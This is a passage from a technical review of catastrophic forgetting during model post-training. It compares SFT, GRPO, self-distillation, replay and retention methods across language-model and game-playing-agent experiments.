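or 0.27 for τ = 1 and 0.00005 for τ = 0.1. Some old behaviour always survives, because the reference model puts it into the target, but there may be very little of it. This cannot fully explain what happens in language models, where Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without the penalty usually forgot about as little as with it.

The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the learner is too simple to match its target. Chen and colleagues simulated a learner as a single bell curve that began on the old behaviour. By the time its overlap with the new behaviour had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. They then gave the learner two curves, one roughly on the old behaviour and one some distance from the new. Under forward KL, overlap with the old behaviour now fell by 0.12, whereas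 reverse KL moved the second curve to the new behaviour and left the first largely in place. The forward-KL samples came only from the new behaviour, so the lack of samples from the old behaviour may also account for part of this difference. When the new behaviour was further from the second curve, the learner began to forget under reverse KL as well.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a starker example, with models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. With a weak KL penalty, 99.6% of their outputs were valid, but the models had collapsed onto very few of the possible valid outputs. Their average distance from the intended distribution was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, although other models of the same kind came within 0.36. The proof that reverse KL finds the right mixture requires a learner that can represent it exactly.

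### What replay changes

Replay can correct the target in SFT. If a fraction λ of the training examples are old, the training distribution becomes λ · p_old + (1 − λ) · p_new. The learner can match this exactly, so the best β is λ. With 5% replay, the company's model would end with an old share of 0.05 and a true loss of 0.83. This is far better than the unbounded loss without replay, but half of the training examples would have to be old to keep the old share at one half.

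The training data must include old examples for the learned β to stay above zero. If developers instead drew 5% of the system's outputs from a saved copy of the old model, the system as a whole would keep an old share of at least 5%, but training on new data would still push the learned β to zero. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan describe this 5% as a floor imposed from outside, not learned by the model.

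Under reverse KL with the full target, the optimum is already correct, and replay solves a sampling problem. If β has fallen to 0.01 and the model trains on batches of 64 of its own outputs, about 53% of the batches contain no old output. An update from such a batch acts much like training on new data alone. If a fraction λ = 0.05 of the samples comes from the old data instead, only about 2% of batches lack an old output. To keep the average update unchanged, each sample must be weighted by its probability under the model divided by its probability under the mixed source. This weight is at most 1/(1 − λ), about 1.05 here, so the correction adds little noise.

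*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that on-policy reinforcement learning can cause a model to lose abilities even on its own training prompts, and that the extent of the loss varied with the setting.

### Targets made from the model itself

Three recent methods avoid using stored old data by building the target from the model's own distribution. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan work out when each method keeps the old behaviour.

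The first is self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), from *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). The teacher is the model when shown an expert demonstration, and the student is the same model without it. The student generates outputs, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. In the mixture model, the student's old share converges to the share that the demonstration induces in the teacher, provided that the demonstration keeps influencing the teacher and training starts close enough. If a demonstration leaves the teacher with an old share of 20%, the student also ends at 20%, even if the designers wanted a different share. The theorem assumes that the teacher's old share is above zero. *iSDFT* (2026) also notes this dependence on the teacher, which SDFT treats as the complete solution, not just as a direction in which to improve.

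TTT-Discover trains a model while it searches for a solution to one hard problem, rewarding good outputs and penalising distance from a fixed reference model. If new outputs earn higher rewards than old ones and there is no penalty, the optimal share of old behaviour is zero. Any positive penalty weight preserves some old behaviour if the two behaviours have no outputs in common, but if they overlap, the weight must exceed a threshold. This is because, with overlap, removing the last of the old behaviour raises the penalty less steeply, so a large enough reward advantage can outweigh it.

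The target distribution in OAPL is a frozen reference model reweighted by reward, which is the same formula as in the example with τ. OAPL preserves some of the old behaviour whenever the reference model does. But if the reference model has already lost that behaviour and no outputs overlap, OAPL cannot restore it.

### Shared weights and prompts

The mixture model gives the old and new behaviours separate parameters, so it leaves out most of the interference that the two-weight model was built to show. Training can disturb the old part only through outputs that could be mistaken for new ones. Peng and colleagues found that in a real network, training can damage old behaviour even when the two tasks have nothing in common. The exponentially small drift therefore poorly predicts how much a network's old outputs will change.

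The probability model also leaves out prompts. It uses a single β for all of the language model's output, but a language model has a separate distribution for each prompt, and each distribution sums to one. Raising the probability of the right reply to a customer therefore doesn't require lowering the probability of a good summary when a user asks for one. Once prompts are included, the customer-service objective again barely depends on how well the model summarises.

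However, the theorem applies in full within a single prompt. If a request for a poem has many good answers and the new data contain only rhyming ones, the best fit to those data gives unrhymed poems zero probability.

The theorem may also apply across prompts if the model infers the wrong task from a prompt. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proposal that language models forget in this way, and that a carefully chosen prompt can recover the old behaviour. On that view, β resembles a default guess about the task, and training only on new data shifts that guess. The mixture model allows for such a recovery because its old part stays intact even when that part's weight, β, reaches zero.

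## Why two ways of learning the same task forget different amounts

Shenfeld and colleagues found a large difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning when both taught a model the same task from the same prompts. Neither loss has a term for the model's other abilities, so the missing terms alone cannot explain the difference.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. In SFT, the model imitated worked answers, which came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They kept only those that reached the right result. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. A right answer scored 1 and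 a wrong one 0. They left out the usual KL penalty, so no term in the objective favoured staying close to the original model.

They measured forgetting on six standard benchmarks of common sense (HellaSwag), pronoun reference (WinoGrande), general knowledge (MMLU), resistance to popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), following precise instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

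Forgetting depends on training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks. As the new skill improved, scores on old tasks hardly changed under reinforcement learning but fell under SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp drop. Using a larger model did not prevent the loss, as SFT models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all lost much of their earlier ability by the time they reached high accuracy on the chemistry questions.

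### A task with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a small version of the problem, ParityMNIST. The network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many labelings of the images are therefore equally good, just as many texts can solve the same mathematics problem.

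The network had three layers, and its input included a marker for which of two tasks an image belonged to. It was pretrained on 500 images of digits, each labelled with a random digit of the same parity, and 500 images from FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained it on parity alone and measured its accuracy on clothes. None of the losses used in this second stage had a term for clothes. Because of the marker, a network could in principle minimize any of them without changing its answers about clothes, so they were all indifferent objectives.

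GRPO rewarded any digit of the right parity, whereas SFT needed specific labels. One set used 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. A third set, which Shenfeld and colleagues call the oracle, came from the distribution closest to the starting model among those that are always right.

Suppose that for an image of a 4 the starting model gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The closest distribution that is always right drops the odd digits and rescales the even ones to 0.2 each. The three SFT targets then lie at very different distances from the start:

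| Target for an even digit | KL(target ‖ starting model) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 on each even digit (oracle) | 0.11 |
| 0.5 on 0 and 0.5 on 4 | 1.02 |
| Always 0 | 1.71 |

All three score 100% on parity. A network that learns to output 0 every time also has to unlearn four other correct answers, which does not improve its accuracy. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved that this collapse happens to behaviour missing from the training data, and here it happens among the correct answers to a single input.

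Shenfeld and colleagues trained about 500 networks per method, using a wide range of learning rates, and plotted the loss of accuracy on clothes against KL(starting model ‖ trained model), averaged over the parity images. The points from every method lay on one curve, and a quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary labelings gave different trade-offs between parity and clothes, but they followed the same curve. The reverse divergence, KL(trained model ‖ starting model), predicted forgetting nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted it less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71.

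They call this relation an empirical forgetting law. It is useful partly because developers can compute the divergence from new-task prompts, without any of the old data.

The oracle experiment is better evidence that the divergence causes forgetting than the good fit, which shows only a correlation, because the experiment changes the target and keeps SFT as the method. Networks trained on the oracle labels forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning kept about as much old accuracy as that network had. Imitation is therefore not destructive in itself, and how much a model forgets depends a good deal on what it imitates.

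The oracle result is less surprising, though, given how the model was pretrained. The digits' pretraining labels were chosen at random from those with the right parity, so the oracle's labels are close to the old ones, and training on them is much like continuing half of pretraining. A company that buys worked answers from outside doesn't have data that so closely matches its model's earlier training.

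Every run omitted the same term from its loss, yet the amount of forgetting varied widely. The missing term explains why accuracy on clothes could fall, but not why it fell further under one set of labels than another. When many solutions satisfy the training objective equally well, what the model forgets depends on which one training reaches.

### Why on-policy updates select nearby solutions

With a reward of 1 or 0 and no other adjustments, wrong answers have no effect on the update, so reinforcement learning amounts to imitating the model's own correct answers. Discarding the wrong answers leaves the proportions among the right ones as they were, and Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always right lies closer to the current model p. The distance is

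KL(q ‖ p) = −log p(correct)

For the example above, p(correct) is 0.9, which gives the 0.11 in the table. The model samples again after each update, so its next target is again the nearest one, whereas in SFT the teacher sets a target that stays fixed.

Under certain conditions, repeating these steps leads to the policy closest to the starting model among all policies that always answer correctly. The proof requires that the model's possible distributions form an exponential family and that one of them solve the task perfectly. A neural network's distributions generally don't form such a family, so Shenfeld and colleagues offer the proof as an explanation of a bias, not a guarantee. The proof also covers only the new task's prompts, and the researchers say they cannot yet explain why a large shift on those prompts should damage answers to quite different ones.

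Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way, because algorithms such as GRPO also push wrong answers down. Song Lai and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that learning from these negative examples was what protected old abilities. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Answers from the model itself | Answers from outside |
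|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers pushed down | GRPO | SimPO |
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. The difference came from the source of the answers, and the negative examples had little effect.

Two later theoretical papers attribute the forgetting to the same cause. In the simplified setting of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated. The match between teacher and student therefore matters. With demonstrations from Qwen3-32B, a Gemma model forgot much more broadly than a smaller model from the teacher's family did. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple classifier trained on labels that are all correct. SFT still makes it forget, because fitting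 the labels also means fitting an arbitrary preference among correct answers, such as labelling every even digit 0. Fitting that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers.

### Fresh answers from the model itself

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about on-policy data with different experiments. They used four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights and three new tasks: IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

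When the 8-billion-weight Llama model was trained on MMLU questions, SFT raised its score by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points and slightly improved the average on the other tasks. SFT sometimes produced the larger gain on the trained task. It raised a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's instruction-following score by 24.2 points, compared with 17.0 for GRPO, but lowered the average on the other tasks by 5.6 points, compared with 0.2.

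Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare each answer with the rest of its group. The Llama model gained only 8.6 points on the MMLU questions, but again its other scores did not fall. They argue that comparing answers within a group affects how well a model learns but has little effect on what it retains.

One of Chen and colleagues' results fits poorly with the argument about nearby solutions. In the method they call Self-SFT, developers collect the starting model's own answers once, keep the correct ones and train on those. In theory, the target is the correct distribution closest to the starting model, but training on it still caused severe forgetting. The smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks while learning MMLU this way, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

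The likely explanation is that each prompt had at most five answers. A model that memorises five samples can end up far from the distribution that produced them, and this one did. Its KL divergence from the starting model was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. It seems the answers need to be fairly recent, but the model does not have to write new ones at every step.

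### How much of the gap is the learning rate

A smaller update can also change less of the model's existing behavior. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, showed that a lower learning rate removes much of the damage from SFT while the model learns the new domain about as well. Neither this nor any other remedy they tried removed all of the damage in every case.

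Chen and colleagues had tested this and were less encouraged. With a learning rate ten times lower, Self-SFT forgot less, but the models did not reach the same score on the new task even after five times as many passes through the data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, lowered the learning rate and also the batch size, the number of examples that go into each update. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass, which gives a slow learner more chances. They reran several of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on Llama models. In the table, the first number is the gain on the new task and the second is the average drop on the others, both in percentage points:

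| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| 8 billion weights, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| 1 billion weights, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1 billion weights, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

In the first row, the loss function and the training examples stayed the same, and a 33-point drop disappeared. Most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning also disappeared, though GRPO still protected the smaller model better than SFT did. There is some doubt about the original settings. Joshi and colleagues took them from the code that Chen and colleagues released, which uses a learning rate ten times higher for the larger model than the paper lists. The reruns by Joshi and colleagues did reproduce the pattern of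 heavy forgetting under SFT.

Much of the SFT penalty in earlier work may therefore come from how researchers choose their settings. If they measure only the new task, they will pick the run with the highest score, which can cause far more forgetting than a run scoring a point or two lower. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved revealed this forgetting, so developers have to test at least a few old abilities.

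Poor tuning cannot fully explain the results in *RL's Razor*, because Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size and kept the best trade-offs. But their results are hard to reconcile with those of Joshi and colleagues, who used SFT on the same chemistry dataset to raise a 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score from 33.9% to 68.6%, while its average on nine old abilities fell only from 61.9% to 60.5%. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting under SFT that Shenfeld's group reported in a later paper, which introduced the self-distillation method SDFT, and do not know why.

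Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with a second on-policy method, self-distillation (SDFT). With settings chosen for both learning and retention, the two did about equally well on chemistry and tool use. SDFT did better on American bar exam questions, where the model gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, compared with a gain of 23.3 and a loss of 9.9 under SFT. SDFT also worked across a wider range of learning rates, although it still caused catastrophic forgetting when the rate was high enough.

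*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trained a weak model to match a stronger model's probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), varying the learning rate independently of which model wrote the text. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate, not on the source of the text. In this setting, the weak model learns from the stronger model's probabilities for all the alternatives, which pushes it less toward one arbitrary answer than imitating finished texts would.

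This is consistent with the forgetting law, because a gentle run may also end closer to the starting model in KL divergence, and the ParityMNIST curve included runs at many learning rates. But it weakens the claim that a model must learn from its own outputs to keep its abilities.

### Tokens that contradict a confident model

A few tokens in an SFT dataset can cause most of the forgetting, even when the model already predicts most of the others well. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looks for these tokens using the probability the model gives to the token in the training text and the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one or a few tokens. If both are low, the model has put nearly all its probability on other tokens, and the paper calls this a confident conflict. In its example, the model would label a picture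 "ball", but the training data label it "truncated icosahedron". Confident conflicts are common in SFT data and rare in text the model has written itself.

When the loss excluded tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures, forgetting nearly vanished on their benchmarks. They attribute the damage to the very large gradients these tokens produce, but a calculation suggests that gradient size is only part of the cause. Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.01. The gradient with respect to the network's output scores has a length of about 1.39 if a single rival token has a probability of 0.97, and about 0.99 if 99 rivals have 0.01 each. The first gradient is only about 40% longer, but in that case training also has to overturn a 97-to-1 preference, which takes many steps in much the same direction.

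Their method multiplies the loss on each token by the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Tokens the model is unsure about keep almost their full weight, while tokens that contradict a confident prediction get very little. Qwen3-4B averaged 81.1 on three general benchmarks before training. After training on mathematics, it averaged 76.5 with ordinary SFT and 80.1 with the weighted loss, and the two versions were almost equal in mathematics. GLM4-9B's general average fell from 76.6 to 70.6 with ordinary SFT and to 72.7 with the weighted loss, so much of the forgetting remained.

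The model needs some of the conflicting tokens. A version that dropped the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy scored 65.6 in mathematics, below the 68.3 the model scored before this training. Diao and colleagues also acknowledge that when training is meant to correct an outdated fact of which the model is confident, the weighting suppresses the updates that would correct it. In that case the objective really is opposed to the old behaviour. Developers lose little by ignoring the conflict when the teacher has merely phrased a right answer differently, because it then exists only in the labels.

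### Where the KL law fails

If divergence from the starting model drives forgetting, penalising that divergence should reduce forgetting. Diao and colleagues tried SFT with a KL penalty on three models. The penalty reduced the average drop on general benchmarks from 4.6 to 1.5 points in one model, but in the other two the drop was slightly larger with the penalty than without it (3.9 against 3.2, and 6.1 against 6.0). These results are stronger evidence against the penalty as a remedy than against the link between divergence and forgetting, because a penalty can fail by being too weak.

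Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) tested the law in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained two language models on documents containing new facts, using several variants of fine-tuning, and correlated the divergence on the new material with the drop in instruction following and in mathematics. For invented news stories, all four correlations were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54. For biomedical texts, three of the four were negative, so models that diverged more tended to forget less. Each correlation rests on only six data points and is weak evidence alone, but together they look very different from the single curve found with ParityMNIST. Having the original model rephrase the documents, so that the training text was closer to its own outputs, did not reliably reduce forgetting.

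Other studies give mixed evidence. *GFT* (2026) found the expected pattern in a small mathematics model: SFT moved furthest from the starting model and forgot the most, while GRPO stayed close to it. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models moved almost equally far from the original, but one retained 95% of its earlier performance and the other 83%. That study used a different measure of distance, so its result is evidence against a general rule that more drift means more forgetting, but not directly against KL. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues reported that a model trained by reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence than an SFT model but forgot less. However, they measured the divergence on the old tasks, and their reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so the two runs were not independent.

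Chen and colleagues tested this most directly by measuring the same divergence as Shenfeld and colleagues in their own two smallest models. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52 across all methods and tasks. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting on every task, as the law predicts, but the two kinds of SFT sometimes reversed the predicted order. On MMLU, training the small Llama model on the larger model's answers produced more divergence than training it on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but less forgetting. The law held even less well between tasks. A Qwen model that learned Countdown with GRPO had a divergence of 34.9 and lost 0.9 points elsewhere, while the same model had a divergence of only 3.0 after learning MMLU from its own filtered answers and lost 14.0 points.

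## Agents that lose skills in situations they are not currently reaching

A company that fine-tunes a model on customer dialogues can see from the loss formula that the loss doesn't cover summaries. In reinforcement learning, training can neglect a skill even when the formula covers it. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for its score over a whole video game. The reward counts every level, but the agent learns from the games it plays itself, so as long as it keeps dying on the first level, its training data includes no later levels.

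Playing more games at the same standard would not help. The gradient of the expected reward J is a sum over states, the situations the agent can be in:

∇J = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The outer sum runs over states s and the inner one over actions a. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability π(a|s), and Q(s, a) is the average reward that follows. The weight d(s) measures how often the current policy visits s. If the policy never visits s, d(s) is zero and s contributes nothing to the gradient, even when the gradient is computed exactly. Each update therefore covers only the part of the task that the agent currently reaches, although J covers the whole task.

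*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) studies how pretrained agents lose skills during fine-tuning. It divides a task's states into CLOSE states, which the agent sees often from the start, and FAR states, which it can reach only through the CLOSE ones. An agent may already know from earlier training how to act in FAR states. But practising on CLOSE states changes the weights that both skills share, so the agent can lose the FAR skill before it reaches the states where it would use it.

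"Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem" describes two situations in which agents lose skills in states they are not currently reaching. In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent handles states that come late in the task (FAR) well, but not those it meets early (CLOSE). In an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly faulty copy of a good one. It plays decently everywhere, but its small errors add up, so it seldom reaches the FAR states.

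### An exact gradient that still loses the skill

A task with two states is enough to produce a state coverage gap. In the first state, the agent moves on with probability θ and earns 1, or stays and earns nothing. In the second, it stays with probability f and earns 1 each time, or falls back to the first state and loses 1. Rewards count for 10% less with each step of delay. A single number controls both choices, because

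f = 2|θ − 0.5|

At θ = 0 the agent never leaves the first state, but it would behave perfectly in the second, where f is 1. At θ = 1 it behaves perfectly in both states and earns a total discounted reward of 10.

Gradient ascent from θ = 0 raises θ, which at first lowers f. The lower f reduces reward only once the agent starts reaching the second state, because an agent that never gets there earns zero whatever f is. Training then settles at θ = 0.11, where the agent stays in the second state with probability 0.78 and earns a total of 2.22. The agent lost part of a perfect skill and ended far short of the best policy, even though the reward function was complete and the gradient had no sampling error.

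How much a skill degrades again depends on how the two parts of the task share weights. In another small example from Wołczyk and colleagues, an agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its input is −c on the way out and c on the way back. Its probability of stepping right increases with w · input + b. The agent has learned only the way back.

This is the two-weight model again, with inputs (−c, 1) and (c, 1), whose inner product is 1 − c². If c is below 1, an update that makes "right" more likely on the way out also makes it more likely on the way back, where it is wrong. If c is 1, the update has no effect on the way back. Consistent with this calculation, agents in the experiments forgot more when c was smaller. They also forgot more when the apple was further away, because they reached it less often early in training and so got less practice at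 returning.

### Robots, temples and dungeons

The clearest large experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to do four jobs in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object to a given place, remove a bolt from a wall, and push an object around a wall. Wołczyk and colleagues first trained a network on the last two jobs until it succeeded every time, then fine-tuned it on the whole sequence.

While the network was learning to hammer and push, it lost the ability to do the two tasks it had already learned. After 100,000 steps, its success rate at pushing an object around a wall was zero, although it still gave the right action a high probability in some states. After 500,000 steps, it gave the old actions a low probability in every state. It eventually relearned the task, but the old actions never regained their former probabilities, so it had apparently found a different solution. Over the whole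 sequence, the pretrained network did no better than one that started from random weights. Each task had its own output layer, so the interference must have come from the shared layers.

When Wołczyk and colleagues moved the two familiar jobs to the front of the sequence, so that the network practised them from the start, the network forgot nothing. Plain fine-tuning did as well as methods designed to prevent forgetting, or slightly better. Because the four jobs and the pretraining were the same as before, this result is better evidence for the coverage explanation than the original collapse, which might have had many causes.

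They also varied the number of unfamiliar jobs that came first, and scored the benefit of pretraining on a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch and 1 means succeeding every time from the beginning. For pushing around a wall, plain fine-tuning scored 0.18 after one unfamiliar job and 0.00 after four. The results show that one unfamiliar job was enough to destroy most of the benefit. They do not establish that a longer wait made things worse, because the uncertainty range for the first score is −0.19 to 0.43.

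A second experiment used *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from the seventh room onward, then had it play from the first room and regularly tested it in the seventh. Its success rate there fell considerably and began to recover only after about 20 million steps, when the agent started to reach that room in its own games. The rate never returned to its original level.

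Retention methods prevented much of this loss. Behavioural cloning stores states from pretraining and penalises the agent for departing from its old action probabilities in them. Episodic memory keeps old experience in the pool the agent learns from. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skill. With behavioural cloning, the robot completed all four jobs in 80% of attempts, more than with either of the other methods. Storing only 100 states preserved much of the benefit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, behavioural cloning and EWC kept the success rate in the seventh room steady.

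The imperfect cloning gap appeared in *NetHack*, a dungeon game with a new random layout every game. The starting network had learned to imitate the best-performing *NetHack* bot, a rule-based program called AutoAscend, from 115 billion recorded steps of play. It averaged 5,218 points, the best score for a neural network at the time, but rarely left the first level. Wołczyk and colleagues fine-tuned it with the game score as the reward. They also tried kickstarting, which penalises the agent for departing from its old policy in the states it currently visits.

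| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning was supposed to increase the score but reduced it to about an eighth of its starting value, while kickstarting doubled the starting score.

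Lost skill on the deeper levels can explain only part of that collapse. The starting network must have earned many of its points on the first level, since it rarely went further, and fine-tuning had plenty of samples from there. The fine-tuned agent also ended up scoring below an agent trained from scratch that hardly left the first level either. Something else seems to have damaged its play even in states it visited constantly. Wołczyk and colleagues also switched off the entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied actions, when they used a retention method, so the retention method was not the only difference from plain fine-tuning. The robot experiment demonstrates the coverage gap more clearly than *NetHack* does, although the *NetHack* scores are more dramatic.

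### Why kickstarting worked in only one of the three

Kickstarting and behavioural cloning use the same penalty in different states. With π* for the pretrained policy and π for the current one, the penalties are

behavioural cloning: average of KL(π* ‖ π) over stored states

kickstarting: average of KL(π* ‖ π) over states that π visits

In *NetHack*, the pretrained network chose fairly good actions wherever the agent was. A penalty for departing from that network's behavior kept the agent's play from deteriorating on the first level. The agent could therefore still reach deeper levels, where the penalty also protected its skills.

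The robot's pretrained policy had never learned to hammer a nail, and the temple explorer's had never learned to cross the first room, so neither could guide the agent at the start. Kickstarting therefore pulled the agent towards useless actions in the early states, where it needed to change. It also did not protect the skills the agent needed later, because the agent was not visiting the states that required them. Kickstarting failed completely in both tasks. Behavioural cloning left the agent free to learn in the early states and preserved its behaviour in the later ones.

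In *NetHack*, kickstarting produced a higher overall score than behavioural cloning but was worse at protecting a skill the agent was not yet in a position to use. In one branch deep in the dungeon, the player has to solve Sokoban puzzles by pushing boulders. Solving them brings no immediate reward but gives access to equipment that helps for the rest of the game. Wołczyk and colleagues tested the agents from saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached a Sokoban level. Agents trained with kickstarting had trouble keeping the skill because kickstarting used samples from their own games, which never got that far early in training. Behavioural cloning used AutoAscend's games, so it trained the agent on Sokoban throughout.

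Retention can also preserve bad behavior. If the old policy performs poorly in the stored states, a penalty for deviating from it prevents improvement. In many tasks, developers cannot easily tell which states to protect.

### Prompts that stop producing a gradient

Developers training a language model to answer mathematics questions can draw prompts at random from a fixed set throughout training, so the model doesn't have to get through easy questions to reach hard ones. But which prompts change the weights still depends on what the model can currently do.

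GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. For a model that answers a prompt correctly with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers is silent in this way:

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that all eight answers in a group are right is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.9 and 92% at p = 0.99. When p is very low, most groups are all wrong. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports that a small model solved 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems with one style of prompt. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight contain no right answer.

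Large parts of a training set can stop contributing to training. In *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) counted the prompts to which Qwen2.5 models gave only right answers. Before training there were none. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the share of such prompts was 8.7% for a model with 3 billion weights, 21.3% for one with 7 billion and 74.8% for one with 32 billion. Some of this mastery was fragile, as the largest model's share fell to 34.8% when Liu and colleagues made its choice of words somewhat more random.

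A prompt that the model has mastered is partly protected against lasting damage. If updates for other prompts cause the model to get some of its answers wrong, the sampled group will again contain both right and wrong answers when the prompt next comes up, and the gradient will return. A prompt that the model rarely solves lacks this protection, because once its success rate is so low that no sampled answer is right, the reward gives no gradient to raise it.

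In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) rechecked prompts that had once produced only right answers. Of 1,275 later checks, 269 (about 21%) produced a mix of right and wrong answers. That figure alone is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model with a steady 97% chance of solving a prompt will make at least one mistake in eight attempts 22% of the time.

Their comparison of early and late review is more convincing. Starting from the same saved model, they returned the same mastered prompts to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of prompts reviewed immediately. Chance mistakes by a model of constant ability would not produce that pattern.

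### Measuring what training gains and loses

A model's average accuracy can rise while it loses the ability to solve some problems. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The chance that a single answer was right kept improving, but after about 300 steps the models solved fewer of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than they had before training. Learning some problems had made correct solutions to others less likely. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to sampling from the current model, which gives most of the learning signal to problems it already solves often.

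Jingyan Shen and colleagues at New York University and Microsoft Research call such losses endogenous forgetting, because they come from changes that training itself causes in its effective data, while the dataset stays fixed. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* they introduce two measures that separate gains from losses. Let m(q, t) be the probability that the model answers prompt q correctly at checkpoint t, and let m*(q, t) be the highest value it has reached so far. Then, averaging over prompts,

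attained gain = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, 0)

unrecovered loss = average of m*(q, t) − m(q, t)

The change in average accuracy is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 0.2 to 0.9 on one prompt, while on another it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 and then drops to 0.4. Averaged over the two prompts, the attained gain is 0.6 and the unrecovered loss is 0.2, but average accuracy shows only the net improvement of 0.4.

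Both measures can overstate forgetting, because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. A model can therefore appear to have forgotten something when its true ability has not changed. Shen and colleagues describe a correction that uses half of the sampled answers to pick the best checkpoint and the other half to measure it. In any case, differences between two training methods are safer to interpret than the absolute figures, since the bias affects both.

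### The same answers in a different order

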